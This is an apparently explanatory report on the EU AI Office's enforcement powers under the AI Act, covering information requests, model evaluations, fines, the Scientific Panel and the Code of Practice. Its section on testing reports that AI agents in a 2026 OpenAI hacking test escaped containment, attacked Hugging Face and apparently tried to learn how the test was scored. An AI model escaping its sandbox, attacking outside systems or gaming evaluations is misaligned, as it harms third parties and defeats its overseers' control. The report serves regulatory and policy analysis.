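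The AI Office's powers legally belong to the European Commission. The AI Act treats every reference to the office as a reference to the Commission, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act in which the law firm Osborne Clarke marks the changes lawmakers made in July 2026.

### The duties behind the powers

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies based outside the EU, such as American developers. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it in the EU as a commercial activity, even if users pay nothing.

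Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give the companies that build on the model the information they need. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the material it used for training (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). These duties mostly concern openness rather than safety.

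The safety duties come from Article 55 and cover only models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the law, defines this as a risk specific to the abilities of the most capable models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread widely. The Commission's examples include chemical and biological incidents, cyber-attacks and loss of control over AI. A provider of such a model must

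- evaluate the model;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks to the EU that may come from the model's "development, the placing on the market, or the use", in the wording given in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against cyber-attack.

As Just Security complained, Article 55 doesn't say how small a risk must become.

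The duty to report incidents covers only serious ones. Osborne Clarke's copy defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An AI agent that broke into a company's computers and copied some files might not meet this definition. That could depend on whether the files contained personal data, whose protection is a fundamental right under EU law.

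These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date, and providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

### Requests for information

The Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted and the deadline. The provider must supply the information. Its lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible for any mistakes or omissions.

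According to WSGR, the office has called "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its preferred initial tool, and may use its formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns. It can also learn about problems from companies that build products on a general-purpose model, which have a legal right to complain about the model's provider, and from whistleblowers, who can report through a confidential channel.

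Whether a company may ignore a request from the office depends on what the request is about. The Act calls a finished product such as ChatGPT an AI system, as distinct from the general-purpose models it runs on. The July 2026 amendments gave the office sole charge of many AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). For these systems, Mondaq explains, the office can send either a simple request or a request by decision. A company does not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. A request by decision is binding, and the Commission can also fine the company for an incomplete reply.

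Under Article 91, a provider must answer every request about a model, and the Commission can fine it for not answering. A developer could therefore legally ignore a simple request about its chatbot, but not a request about the model inside it.

A request under Article 91 must mention the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but it need not mention the fine for not responding. A provider that didn't respond might object that it was never warned. The objection would probably fail, because Article 101 expressly lists failure to comply with a request as a ground for a fine.

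### Access to the model

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model in two situations, but the office must consult the AI Board first. It may evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies, if the documents and information gathered under Article 91 are insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, particularly after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel, though this kind of investigation does not require an alert or an unsatisfactory answer to a request.

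The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission gets access to a model. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026). The Commission adopts a decision that specifies the technical means, conditions and deadline for access. It can demand access to the model through an ordinary software interface, as well as to the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model. It can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. The company may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.

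On paper, the Commission has far better access than AISI. A developer decides what AISI may see and could in principle watch how AISI's team attacks the model, but the Commission can overrule a developer on both points. However, the exclusion for testing appears to leave the Commission with no right to access a model before release, while AISI often gets that access by agreement.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests, including members of the Scientific Panel. Before choosing them, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This check may be demanding because the field is small and developers hire many of the same specialists to test their models. The provider can object to an expert but cannot veto their appointment.

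### Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw

The Act describes the next step as a "request" for measures, but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply, so the request works as an order. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, where necessary and appropriate, request a provider to

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to the EU;
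- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Article 54 requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU. The list of articles that the Commission can order companies to comply with does not include Article 55, which contains the safety duties. Suppose the office learns from a company's documents that it never tested whether a powerful model could help someone make biological weapons. The Commission could fine the company for breaching Article 55. But before ordering particular safeguards, it would have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern. That could take months, and the model would presumably stay on sale in the meantime.

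Article 93 sets fewer conditions for the harshest measures. It does not expressly require an evaluation before the Commission restricts or withdraws a model. A court would still expect the Commission to show that a withdrawal was necessary, which would be hard without test results.

A developer can avoid an order by offering, during talks with the office, to mitigate a systemic risk. The Commission can then make the offer binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. For a regulator with few staff, a binding promise may be more useful than a fine that takes years to defend in court. If the company breaks its promise, the Commission can reopen the case.

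Under Article 5 of its implementing regulation, the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it must show an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and find on first examination that the provider has broken the Act.

The Commission's power to order interim measures, such as blocking a launch, may not survive a legal challenge. It comes from a regulation the Commission wrote itself. The Act authorised the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, but the Act's own articles on information, evaluations, measures and fines do not provide for interim measures. A developer whose launch was blocked could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that lawmakers never granted. The Commission might reply that any workable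 procedure includes urgent protection. It could still use the power before a court ruled, and a developer might prefer to negotiate rather than wait for the ruling.

### How large a fine?

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose it if the provider, intentionally or negligently,

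- broke the relevant rules of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation.

The maximum fine for refusing information or access is 3% of turnover or €15 million, because Article 101 sets a single limit for all four cases. Mondaq gives this limit, but Christoph gives a lower one of 1% or €7.5 million. The lower figures match Article 99(5), which covers misleading information about AI systems and does not govern these requests about models.

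The difference matters most for large companies:

| | Provider with €100 million turnover | Provider with €20 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of turnover | €3 million | €600 million |
| Fixed amount | €15 million | €15 million |
| Maximum fine under Article 101 | €15 million | €600 million |
| Maximum under Christoph's lower limit | €7.5 million | €200 million |

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed amount applies, so the maximum fine for the smaller provider here is 15% of its turnover. A frontier developer with €20 billion in revenue risks a smaller share of its turnover but a much larger sum. If it refused access because it feared what testers would find, its maximum fine would be €400 million lower under Christoph's reading than it is under Article 101.

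These fines are maximums. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and what commitments the provider has made, including under the Code of Practice. Some other EU laws have higher maximums. Christoph notes that the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, allows fines of up to 6% of turnover, and the EU's data protection law up to 4%.

A large company might treat one fine as a cost of doing business, so it matters whether the Commission could also charge it for each day it keeps refusing access to a model. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" when it explains how to set amounts, but it grants only the power to impose fines. Legal 500 lists periodic penalties among the office's new powers and connects them with its new role over AI systems. A model developer would therefore have grounds to contest a daily charge, though the Commission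 could presumably fine it again for refusing a new request.

### The provider's rights

A provider has the right to know about proceedings against it, present its arguments and challenge the result, according to RGPD's explanatory guide, *Article 94*. These rights come from a 2019 EU regulation on checking products, according to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, with extra pages allowed for evidence. The provider can also see the Commission's file, but only the provider's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read most of the confidential documents. The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a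 normal maximum of ten years.

The provider can then challenge a fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The risk of an increase might discourage weak challenges. But a developer that considers the Commission's demand unlawful has a real opportunity to contest it. Anthropic had little opportunity to do so in June, when the US Commerce Department restricted its models by private letter.

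### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

During an OpenAI test of hacking ability in July 2026, the company's AI agents broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on two OpenAI models, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Commission officials said OpenAI had told them about the incident before it became public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express).

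Losing control of hundreds of agents is one of the dangers the Act is meant to prevent, but it happened during a test. Article 2(8) excludes from the Act any research, testing or development of a model before the developer places it on the market, except for "testing in real world conditions". The developer must still obey other EU laws.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that this leaves Europeans "unprotected" during research, testing and development. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, rejects the claim. According to The New Indian Express, he told AFP that the Commission can act as early as the testing phase if a developer has lost control of its model and this has affected the EU's internal market. His examples included cyber-attacks and biological or chemical misuse.

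The Act's text supports the legislators if the developer has not released the model. Article 2(8) exempts "any" testing before release, with no exception for loss of control or for effects on the internal market. Regnier's condition resembles the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to a significant impact on the EU market. But that definition describes which risks a provider must manage once the Act applies to its model, and does not extend the Act to models that are not yet on the market.

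Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it requires providers to mitigate risks from a model's development as well as its use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from Apollo Research, interprets this as a duty that applies throughout a covered model's life, including before release. This interpretation is compatible with Article 2(8) if the duty becomes enforceable when the model goes on sale. The Commission could then ask how the developer had handled risks during testing, and fine it for negligence. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, similarly told AFP that developers must "have addressed" safety risks by the time a model reaches the market.

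On that reading, the Commission's power to act on harm caused during testing depends largely on whether the developer later releases the model. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it had behaved, so if the model had caused harm during testing, the Commission might have had no power over it under the Act. If OpenAI had gone on to release the model, the same harm could have become evidence of a breach.

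The exception for real-world testing fits the case badly, though the Commission could also invoke it because the agents attacked a real company. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, a recital, or explanatory note before the articles, describes real-world testing as a special regime for high-risk AI systems. Under the Act, such tests should also follow a plan that sets out their purpose, place, duration and participants, and OpenAI had not planned for its agents to attack Hugging Face. Even if the exception applied, it would only lift the exclusion, and the Commission would still need to show that the duties for general-purpose models covered a model that OpenAI had not released.

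If the models were already on sale in Europe, the exclusion might not cover further tests of them, because it applies to testing "prior to" release. In that case, Regnier's claim would be right, and OpenAI would have had to manage the risk of its agents escaping. A court would then have to decide whether an altered version, such as one with its safeguards switched off, was still the same model.

Companies also use unreleased models for their own work, which makes it harder to tell what the Act covers. Pistillo considers it unsettled whether the Act applies to such use. He proposes that it does, unless the company developed and used the model solely for scientific research and development. Testing before internal use would remain outside the Act under his proposal. One of his arguments is that the law covers AI systems a company supplies for its "own use in the Union". That would be easier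 to apply to a model writing code in a Paris office than to agents being tested in California. Developers also increasingly use their models to build better ones, and they could claim that much of this work falls under the research exception.

Lawyers have contested the Act's reach over models in testing since the Commission began asking about the summer's incidents, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*. To uphold a fine over the Hugging Face attack, a court would have to decide

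- whether OpenAI had already placed the models concerned on the EU market, and whether an altered test version counted as the same model;
- whether the duty to manage risks from "development" applies during testing or only after release;
- whether an accidental escape counts as testing in real-world conditions;
- whether the Commission may punish conduct from July 2026, when the duties already applied but its power to impose fines did not.

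The AI Office may never have to issue an order. If OpenAI answers the Commission's questions and offers improvements, both sides can avoid a ruling that one of them would regret. The legislators are right that the Act leaves a gap, but "unprotected" is too strong, because EU cybersecurity and data protection laws still apply to testing.

### What the office cannot do

The AI Office cannot require a developer to get approval before release. Drug companies need permission to sell a new medicine in the EU, but the AI Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models. The provider assesses its own compliance, releases the model, and answers to the Commission afterwards. An emergency order could delay a launch, but the Commission would need evidence of both an urgent danger and a likely breach, and it might have trouble finding evidence of either in a model it had not tested.

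Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate "the general-purpose AI model concerned", but it does not say the Commission can do so before release, and Article 2(8) excludes testing and development before release from the Act. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) nevertheless reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. A developer can still invite the AI Office to test an unreleased model, as it can invite AISI. The Commission might also try to compel access based on Regnier's reading of the law, but the developer would have a strong case for refusing.

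Article 93 does not expressly give the Commission the power to stop a training run. The Commission can restrict the sale of a model and demand that a provider mitigate a risk, which might in some cases mean changing how the provider trains the model. The exclusion for development limits the use of these powers on a model that a company is training and has never released. Inspectors also cannot visit a developer's offices to examine a model. Mondaq explains that the office's new powers to inspect premises and interview people relate to AI systems.

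The office's orders also apply only to the EU market. A developer that withdrew a model from Europe could keep selling it in the United States, and one that never offered it in Europe might have no obligations to the Commission. This may explain some of the Commission's difficulty over Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic restricted to American organisations. If that restriction meant the model had not been placed on the EU market, the Commission could only ask for it, even with its new powers.

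## What weight do the EU's expert bodies and its Code of Practice carry?

The EU's expert bodies can advise the AI Office, but they cannot give developers orders, and the office is free to reject their advice. The Scientific Panel comes closest to having power of its own, because the office must decide within two weeks whether to act on its formal warnings. There is no public sign that it has issued one. The Code of Practice probably affects developers more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and the office monitors how well they follow it. However, it is hard to identify a safety measure that any of them adopted because of the Code.

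### The Scientific Panel

The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 to renewable two-year terms. Most are academics, and the others work for public bodies, independent research groups or civil society, according to the European Commission. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Its members include Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The panel advises the AI Office on which models pose systemic risks and how to test them, and national authorities can also ask for its help.

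The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Each EU country, and each of the EU's partners in the European Economic Area, gets at least one expert if someone suitable applies, and at most three. Experts from these countries fill at least 48 of the 60 seats, which leaves at most 12 for everyone else, including Americans and Britons.

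Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, thought the quotas were a mistake. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced models. He wanted people who had tested such models independently of the companies. The Commission did find a member from every EU country, and some appointees had the experience Zenner wanted, such as Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the model-testing group Apollo Research.

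The panel cannot demand anything from a developer directly. If it needs a company's documents, the member leading the task must get the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, and then ask the AI Office to request them. The office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate, but it must give its reasons. Only the members working on that task may read any documents obtained.

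### How a qualified alert works

The European Commission's *Article 90* sets out the grounds for a qualified alert, the panel's formal warning, and what it must contain. The implementing regulation supplies the procedure:

1. Members decide to prepare an alert. They do not need an invitation from the AI Office, but they must have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk.
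2. They set out the facts and their reasons, and name a point of contact at the provider. They can add other relevant information, including anything they have gathered themselves.
3. The panel votes. More than half of all its members must agree, which means 31 of the 60.
4. The panel sends the alert through a secure channel, and can later correct or withdraw it.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or request measures from the provider. It must inform the AI Board before it does any of these.
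6. If the office acts, three panel members advise on the measures. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert.

The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, so a request for more evidence can delay the deadline. If the panel sends an alert on 1 March, the office asks for more evidence on 12 March, and the panel supplies it on 2 April, the office has until 16 April. The model can stay on sale throughout.

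An alert therefore obliges the AI Office to reach a decision but does not determine the outcome. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The implementing regulation does not require the office to explain why it has closed an alert, although the office must give reasons for refusing a request for documents.

An alert's influence would be mainly political. If most of the EU's own experts warned about a model, the office closed the alert and the model then caused harm, officials would be under pressure to explain why they had closed it. But that pressure depends on people learning about the alert. The panel's secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material, but the regulation does not expressly require it to publish alerts.

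An alert could also be useful against a provider that denies its model belongs in the top category. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert can lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk, which requires the provider to meet the Act's safety duties.

In July 2025 the Commission intended to rely on these alerts during the year before its enforcement powers began, according to Bertuzzi (2025). But it did not appoint the panel until two months before that year ended, so nobody could issue an alert for most of that time. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's work up to late November 2026 and mentions no alert. This suggests the panel had not issued one by then, though the Commission might have left a confidential alert out of a public summary.

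OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations over the summer, which would have been an obvious subject for an alert. But by October the AI Office was already sending the companies formal questions, so an alert would have added little. The panel instead held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. It then contributed to the office's requests for information, which asked both companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment.

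This gave the panel some influence, because the companies must answer the office's questions whoever drafted them. The Commission does not reveal which questions came from the panel, or whether the office would have asked them anyway. The panel has also had little time to do more, since it first met in person on 23 November and spent that afternoon working out what to study first.

### The Board, the Forum and the Taskforce

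Before evaluating a model, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the board's approval. The board's most important decision for frontier developers so far was to confirm, with the Commission, that the Code of Practice is adequate. Without that decision, companies could not have relied on the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

Most of the board's work concerns other matters, such as industrial AI and national test schemes for self-driving vehicles. Its chair has come from the country holding the EU's rotating presidency, which was Cyprus in March (European Commission, *Seventh AI Board meeting*, 2026) and Ireland in November. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the board has endorsed new rules under which it will elect a chair for two years. The change should give the board more continuity but no new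 powers.

The Advisory Forum brings together academics, civil society groups and companies, including small ones. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent roles, as do standards bodies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). At its second meeting, on 16 November, the forum adopted its rules and elected two co-chairs, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe for non-commercial members and Catarina Santos Nunes of the analytics company Starkdata for commercial ones. It also discussed whether to advise on AI companions or AI agents. The forum's advice is not binding, and there is no sign that it had given any by the time of that meeting.

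The AI Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, a group of companies that have signed the Code. The taskforce cannot bind its members. It is meant to help them apply the Code consistently, and the office can use its meetings to tell developers how it interprets the text.

One such discussion, in July 2026, concerned "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety frameworks, which let a developer go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already released something potentially unsafe. OpenAI put one in its framework in April 2025, three months before the Code came out. The AI Office told the taskforce that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. CADE does not report that any company agreed to change its clause.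 The office's view could still matter if a company invokes its clause and the office has to decide whether the company has kept to the Code.

### Who wrote the Code?

According to the European Commission, the AI Office opened the drafting on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants and set up four working groups. Thirteen independent experts led the work and wrote the text. They included Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who both now sit on the Scientific Panel. The Code was due in May 2025 but came out on 10 July. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counts 40 measures in the fourth and final version.

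Developers had better access to the drafters than most participants did. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced separate sessions in which model providers could discuss the Code with the chairs and vice-chairs. The Commission justified these sessions by saying that the Code is mainly addressed to these companies. This is a fair reason to consult them, since they know which measures are practical. But Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, argued in April 2025 that the arrangement had given large technology companies a structural advantage.

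The best-known weakened clause concerns discrimination. Early drafts listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft, of March 2025, made this assessment optional. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the drafters were narrowing the law. The final Code requires signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but it does not restore discrimination to the compulsory list.

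Critics also objected to the timing of reports. The Future Society, a policy group that Moës led before he became the panel's vice-chair, complained that the AI Office would get vital information about a model only after it was on the market.

It is difficult to prove that lobbying caused these choices. Under the Act, systemic risks must be specific to the most capable models, but much simpler software can also discriminate on a large scale. The drafters therefore had a legal argument for treating discrimination as an optional risk, whatever the companies wanted. Similarly, requiring an early report in the code would have gone further than the Act, which requires no approval before release.

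The companies did not get everything they asked for. In early July 2025, more than 45 of them, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the AI Act by two years. They complained that the Code went beyond the law, and Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already called it unworkable. The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reports that the Commission refused any delay. Google and Mistral later signed the Code anyway, perhaps because the last changes had made it acceptable to them or because they expected to be worse off if they didn't sign.

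### What signatories promise

The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to providers of all general-purpose models. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk and turns the Act's brief safety duties into more specific ones.

| What Article 55 requires | What the Code's safety chapter adds |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Have independent outsiders evaluate it too, unless it is no riskier than a model that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified |
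| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office; report on each new model, explaining why its risks are acceptable |
| Report serious incidents without undue delay | Send a first report within 2 days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted, 5 days after a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days after a death, and 15 days after other serious harm |
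| Protect the model against cyber-attack | Set a security goal that covers at least insiders and outside attackers without state backing |

External evaluation is the Code's largest addition to the Act, which alone would let a company do all its testing itself. But the company chooses the evaluator, and the Code makes an exception if the company searches for a qualified one and fails to find any. Few people are qualified, so this exception could matter a good deal.

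The model report saves the AI Office from requesting the same information. The company must supply the report by the time it releases the model, or supply an interim version by then and the full report within 15 working days. The office can therefore learn what the company thought about the risks, but usually too late to influence the launch.

The safety chapter leaves each signatory to define its own levels of risk and decide which it will accept. Just Security's objection to the Act therefore applies to the Code as well.

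Signatories must also decide who inside the company oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. They must give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. In October 2026, 15 months after the Code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered companies a detailed checklist for dividing up these responsibilities, because this part of the commitment most needed clarifying.

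### What signing means in law

The Code of Practice is not legally binding, even on companies that sign it. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the AI Act, but not merely for breaking the Code.

Signing the Code gives a company an easier way to prove that it complies with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory can point to the measures in the Code, and the AI Office will focus its enforcement on whether the company follows them. Following the Code is evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still find that a company does not comply. The Act reserves the presumption of compliance for companies that follow official European technical standards, so the law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* overstates the Code's benefit by describing it as such a presumption.

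A company may also withdraw its signature at any time or decline to sign an updated version of the Code, which the office must review at least every two years. The office told early signatories that it would not necessarily treat measures they had yet to introduce as broken commitments. A withdrawal would still be noticed, because the Commission publishes the list of signatories, and the company would have to prove in some other way that it complied with the Act.

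### Who signed, and what has refusal cost?

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must therefore find other ways to show that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. From a safety point of view, this matters less than the word "partial" suggests, because xAI accepted the chapter that deals with dangerous abilities.

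Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code of Practice. It objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Soares reported that Meta still had not signed a year later. Meta has since joined a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, however, according to the Croatian technology site Bug (*I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*).

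Meta's refusal to sign the Code has had few publicly visible consequences. The Act still applies to Meta, and the Commission expects companies outside the Code to explain how their own measures satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. It has also warned these companies to expect more requests for information and for access to their models. These burdens fall mostly on lawyers and compliance staff. There is no public report of a fine or an order against Meta over its general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that the Commission has publicly named as receiving questions about the summer's incidents, had both signed the Code.

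The evidence so far is mixed on whether a company benefits from signing, since a signatory can still be investigated after a serious incident and refusing does not bring immediate punishment. Signing may matter more if the AI Office starts to check ordinary compliance, because a signatory would have its framework and model reports ready, while Meta would have to prepare evidence of its compliance from the beginning.

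### Has the Code changed what developers do?

Google added a risk to its safety framework in September 2025, shortly after signing the Code. The version that Google DeepMind published in February 2025 set thresholds for dangerous abilities in areas such as biological weapons, hacking and AI research. The September version added harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could cause large-scale harm. This is one of four risks the Code requires every signatory to assess, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber-attacks, and loss of control.

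The timing is consistent with the Code having prompted the change, but in its announcement Google credited its own research on manipulation, not the Code. Google could have made the same change without signing the Code, and it had known for months from the published drafts what the Code was likely to require. Either way, the Code makes the change harder to reverse, because Google would still have to assess manipulation even if it removed the topic from its framework.

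OpenAI's framework shows why published documents may not show all of the Code's effect. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks and said it would handle it through other policies. Three months later the Code made harmful manipulation a risk that signatories must assess. OpenAI may now assess it in reports to the AI Office that the public does not see in full.

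There is some evidence that developers are telling the Commission more. Commission officials said in The Indian Express that Anthropic and OpenAI had both informed it about the summer's incidents before they became public. The Code's reporting deadlines should produce this kind of early notice. However, the Act itself already required providers to report serious incidents, and the Commission would soon be able to fine them. Either could explain the companies' openness without the Code.

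The Code's defenders could say that it is meant to hold developers to existing good practice rather than invent new practices. The Commission describes the safety chapter as a set of state-of-the-art practices, and several developers had frameworks before the drafting began. If a signatory later wants to drop external testing to save time, it must break a public promise to its regulator. This influence would show up only when a developer came under pressure, and it would often be hard to see because the developer's practices would stay the same.

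This argument works only if the AI Office can tell when a company breaks its promises. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups warn that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, such as how much computing power developers used and how their models performed in tests. In July 2026 the office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, Soares reported. The Commission has asked for 38 more people to handle enforcement, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

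## Has the EU used its powers, and has anything changed?

As far as the public record shows, the EU has used only the mildest of its new powers, which is to send companies formal questions. Between August and early December 2026, the AI Office questioned more than 30 AI companies, then followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission has not announced a model evaluation, an order or a fine. Developers have given the Commission more information and changed some products to comply with the AI Act's transparency rules. There is no good evidence yet that enforcement has made a frontier model safer.

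| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| 24 August | The AI Office sent its first requests for information |
| 1 September | The Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies |
| 14 October | The press named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients |
| 6 November | The office sent both companies further questions about the summer's incidents |
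| 4 December | The press reported that both could expect EU investigations, which the Commission has not publicly confirmed |

### The first requests

The AI Office sent two sets of questions in August, one of them to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, described that set in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office asked how companies protected their models against theft by people or by an AI, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release.

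The other set concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies. Developers must publish a summary of the material they used for training, but many had published only sketchy information or none. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to companies that had not published the summary or had ignored its informal questions about copyright.

The Commission did not name the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received requests. Virkkunen said some providers had received none because her officials had already been in close contact with them for months. A company that received no request may therefore have been cooperating well.

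Sources disagree about when the office sent the requests. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers, and both Euractiv and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported the requests on 26 August. Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about them the following weekend probably explains the later date (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

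Companies had to answer the letters, although Mätzler reports that the office titled them "Simple request for information". A company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, but a provider must answer any request about a general-purpose model, and these letters concerned such models. Mondaq calls the letters legally binding, and Agence Europe reports that Virkkunen said in June that requests would become "mandatory" in August.

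The word "simple" may instead reflect how the office planned to proceed. Euractiv explains that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. A company that ignored the August letter would have broken the law, but the Commission would probably have sent another letter before imposing any penalty. Virkkunen said in November that the companies had answered.

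### From questions to a possible investigation

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of the report. The requests, which Virkkunen described in a speech on 9 October, covered the same topics as the August set and may well have been the same letters.

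Some outlets took this to mean that the Commission had opened a formal case. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said Virkkunen had confirmed an investigation in a speech in Dublin on 14 October. In the passage Constantin quotes, she said the office had "started enforcing these rules" and had sent requests for information. The Star explains that such requests come before a possible formal investigation. In November, Virkkunen was still describing an investigation as something the Commission could open. The Commission was therefore investigating in the sense of requesting information, but it had not publicly opened formal proceedings.

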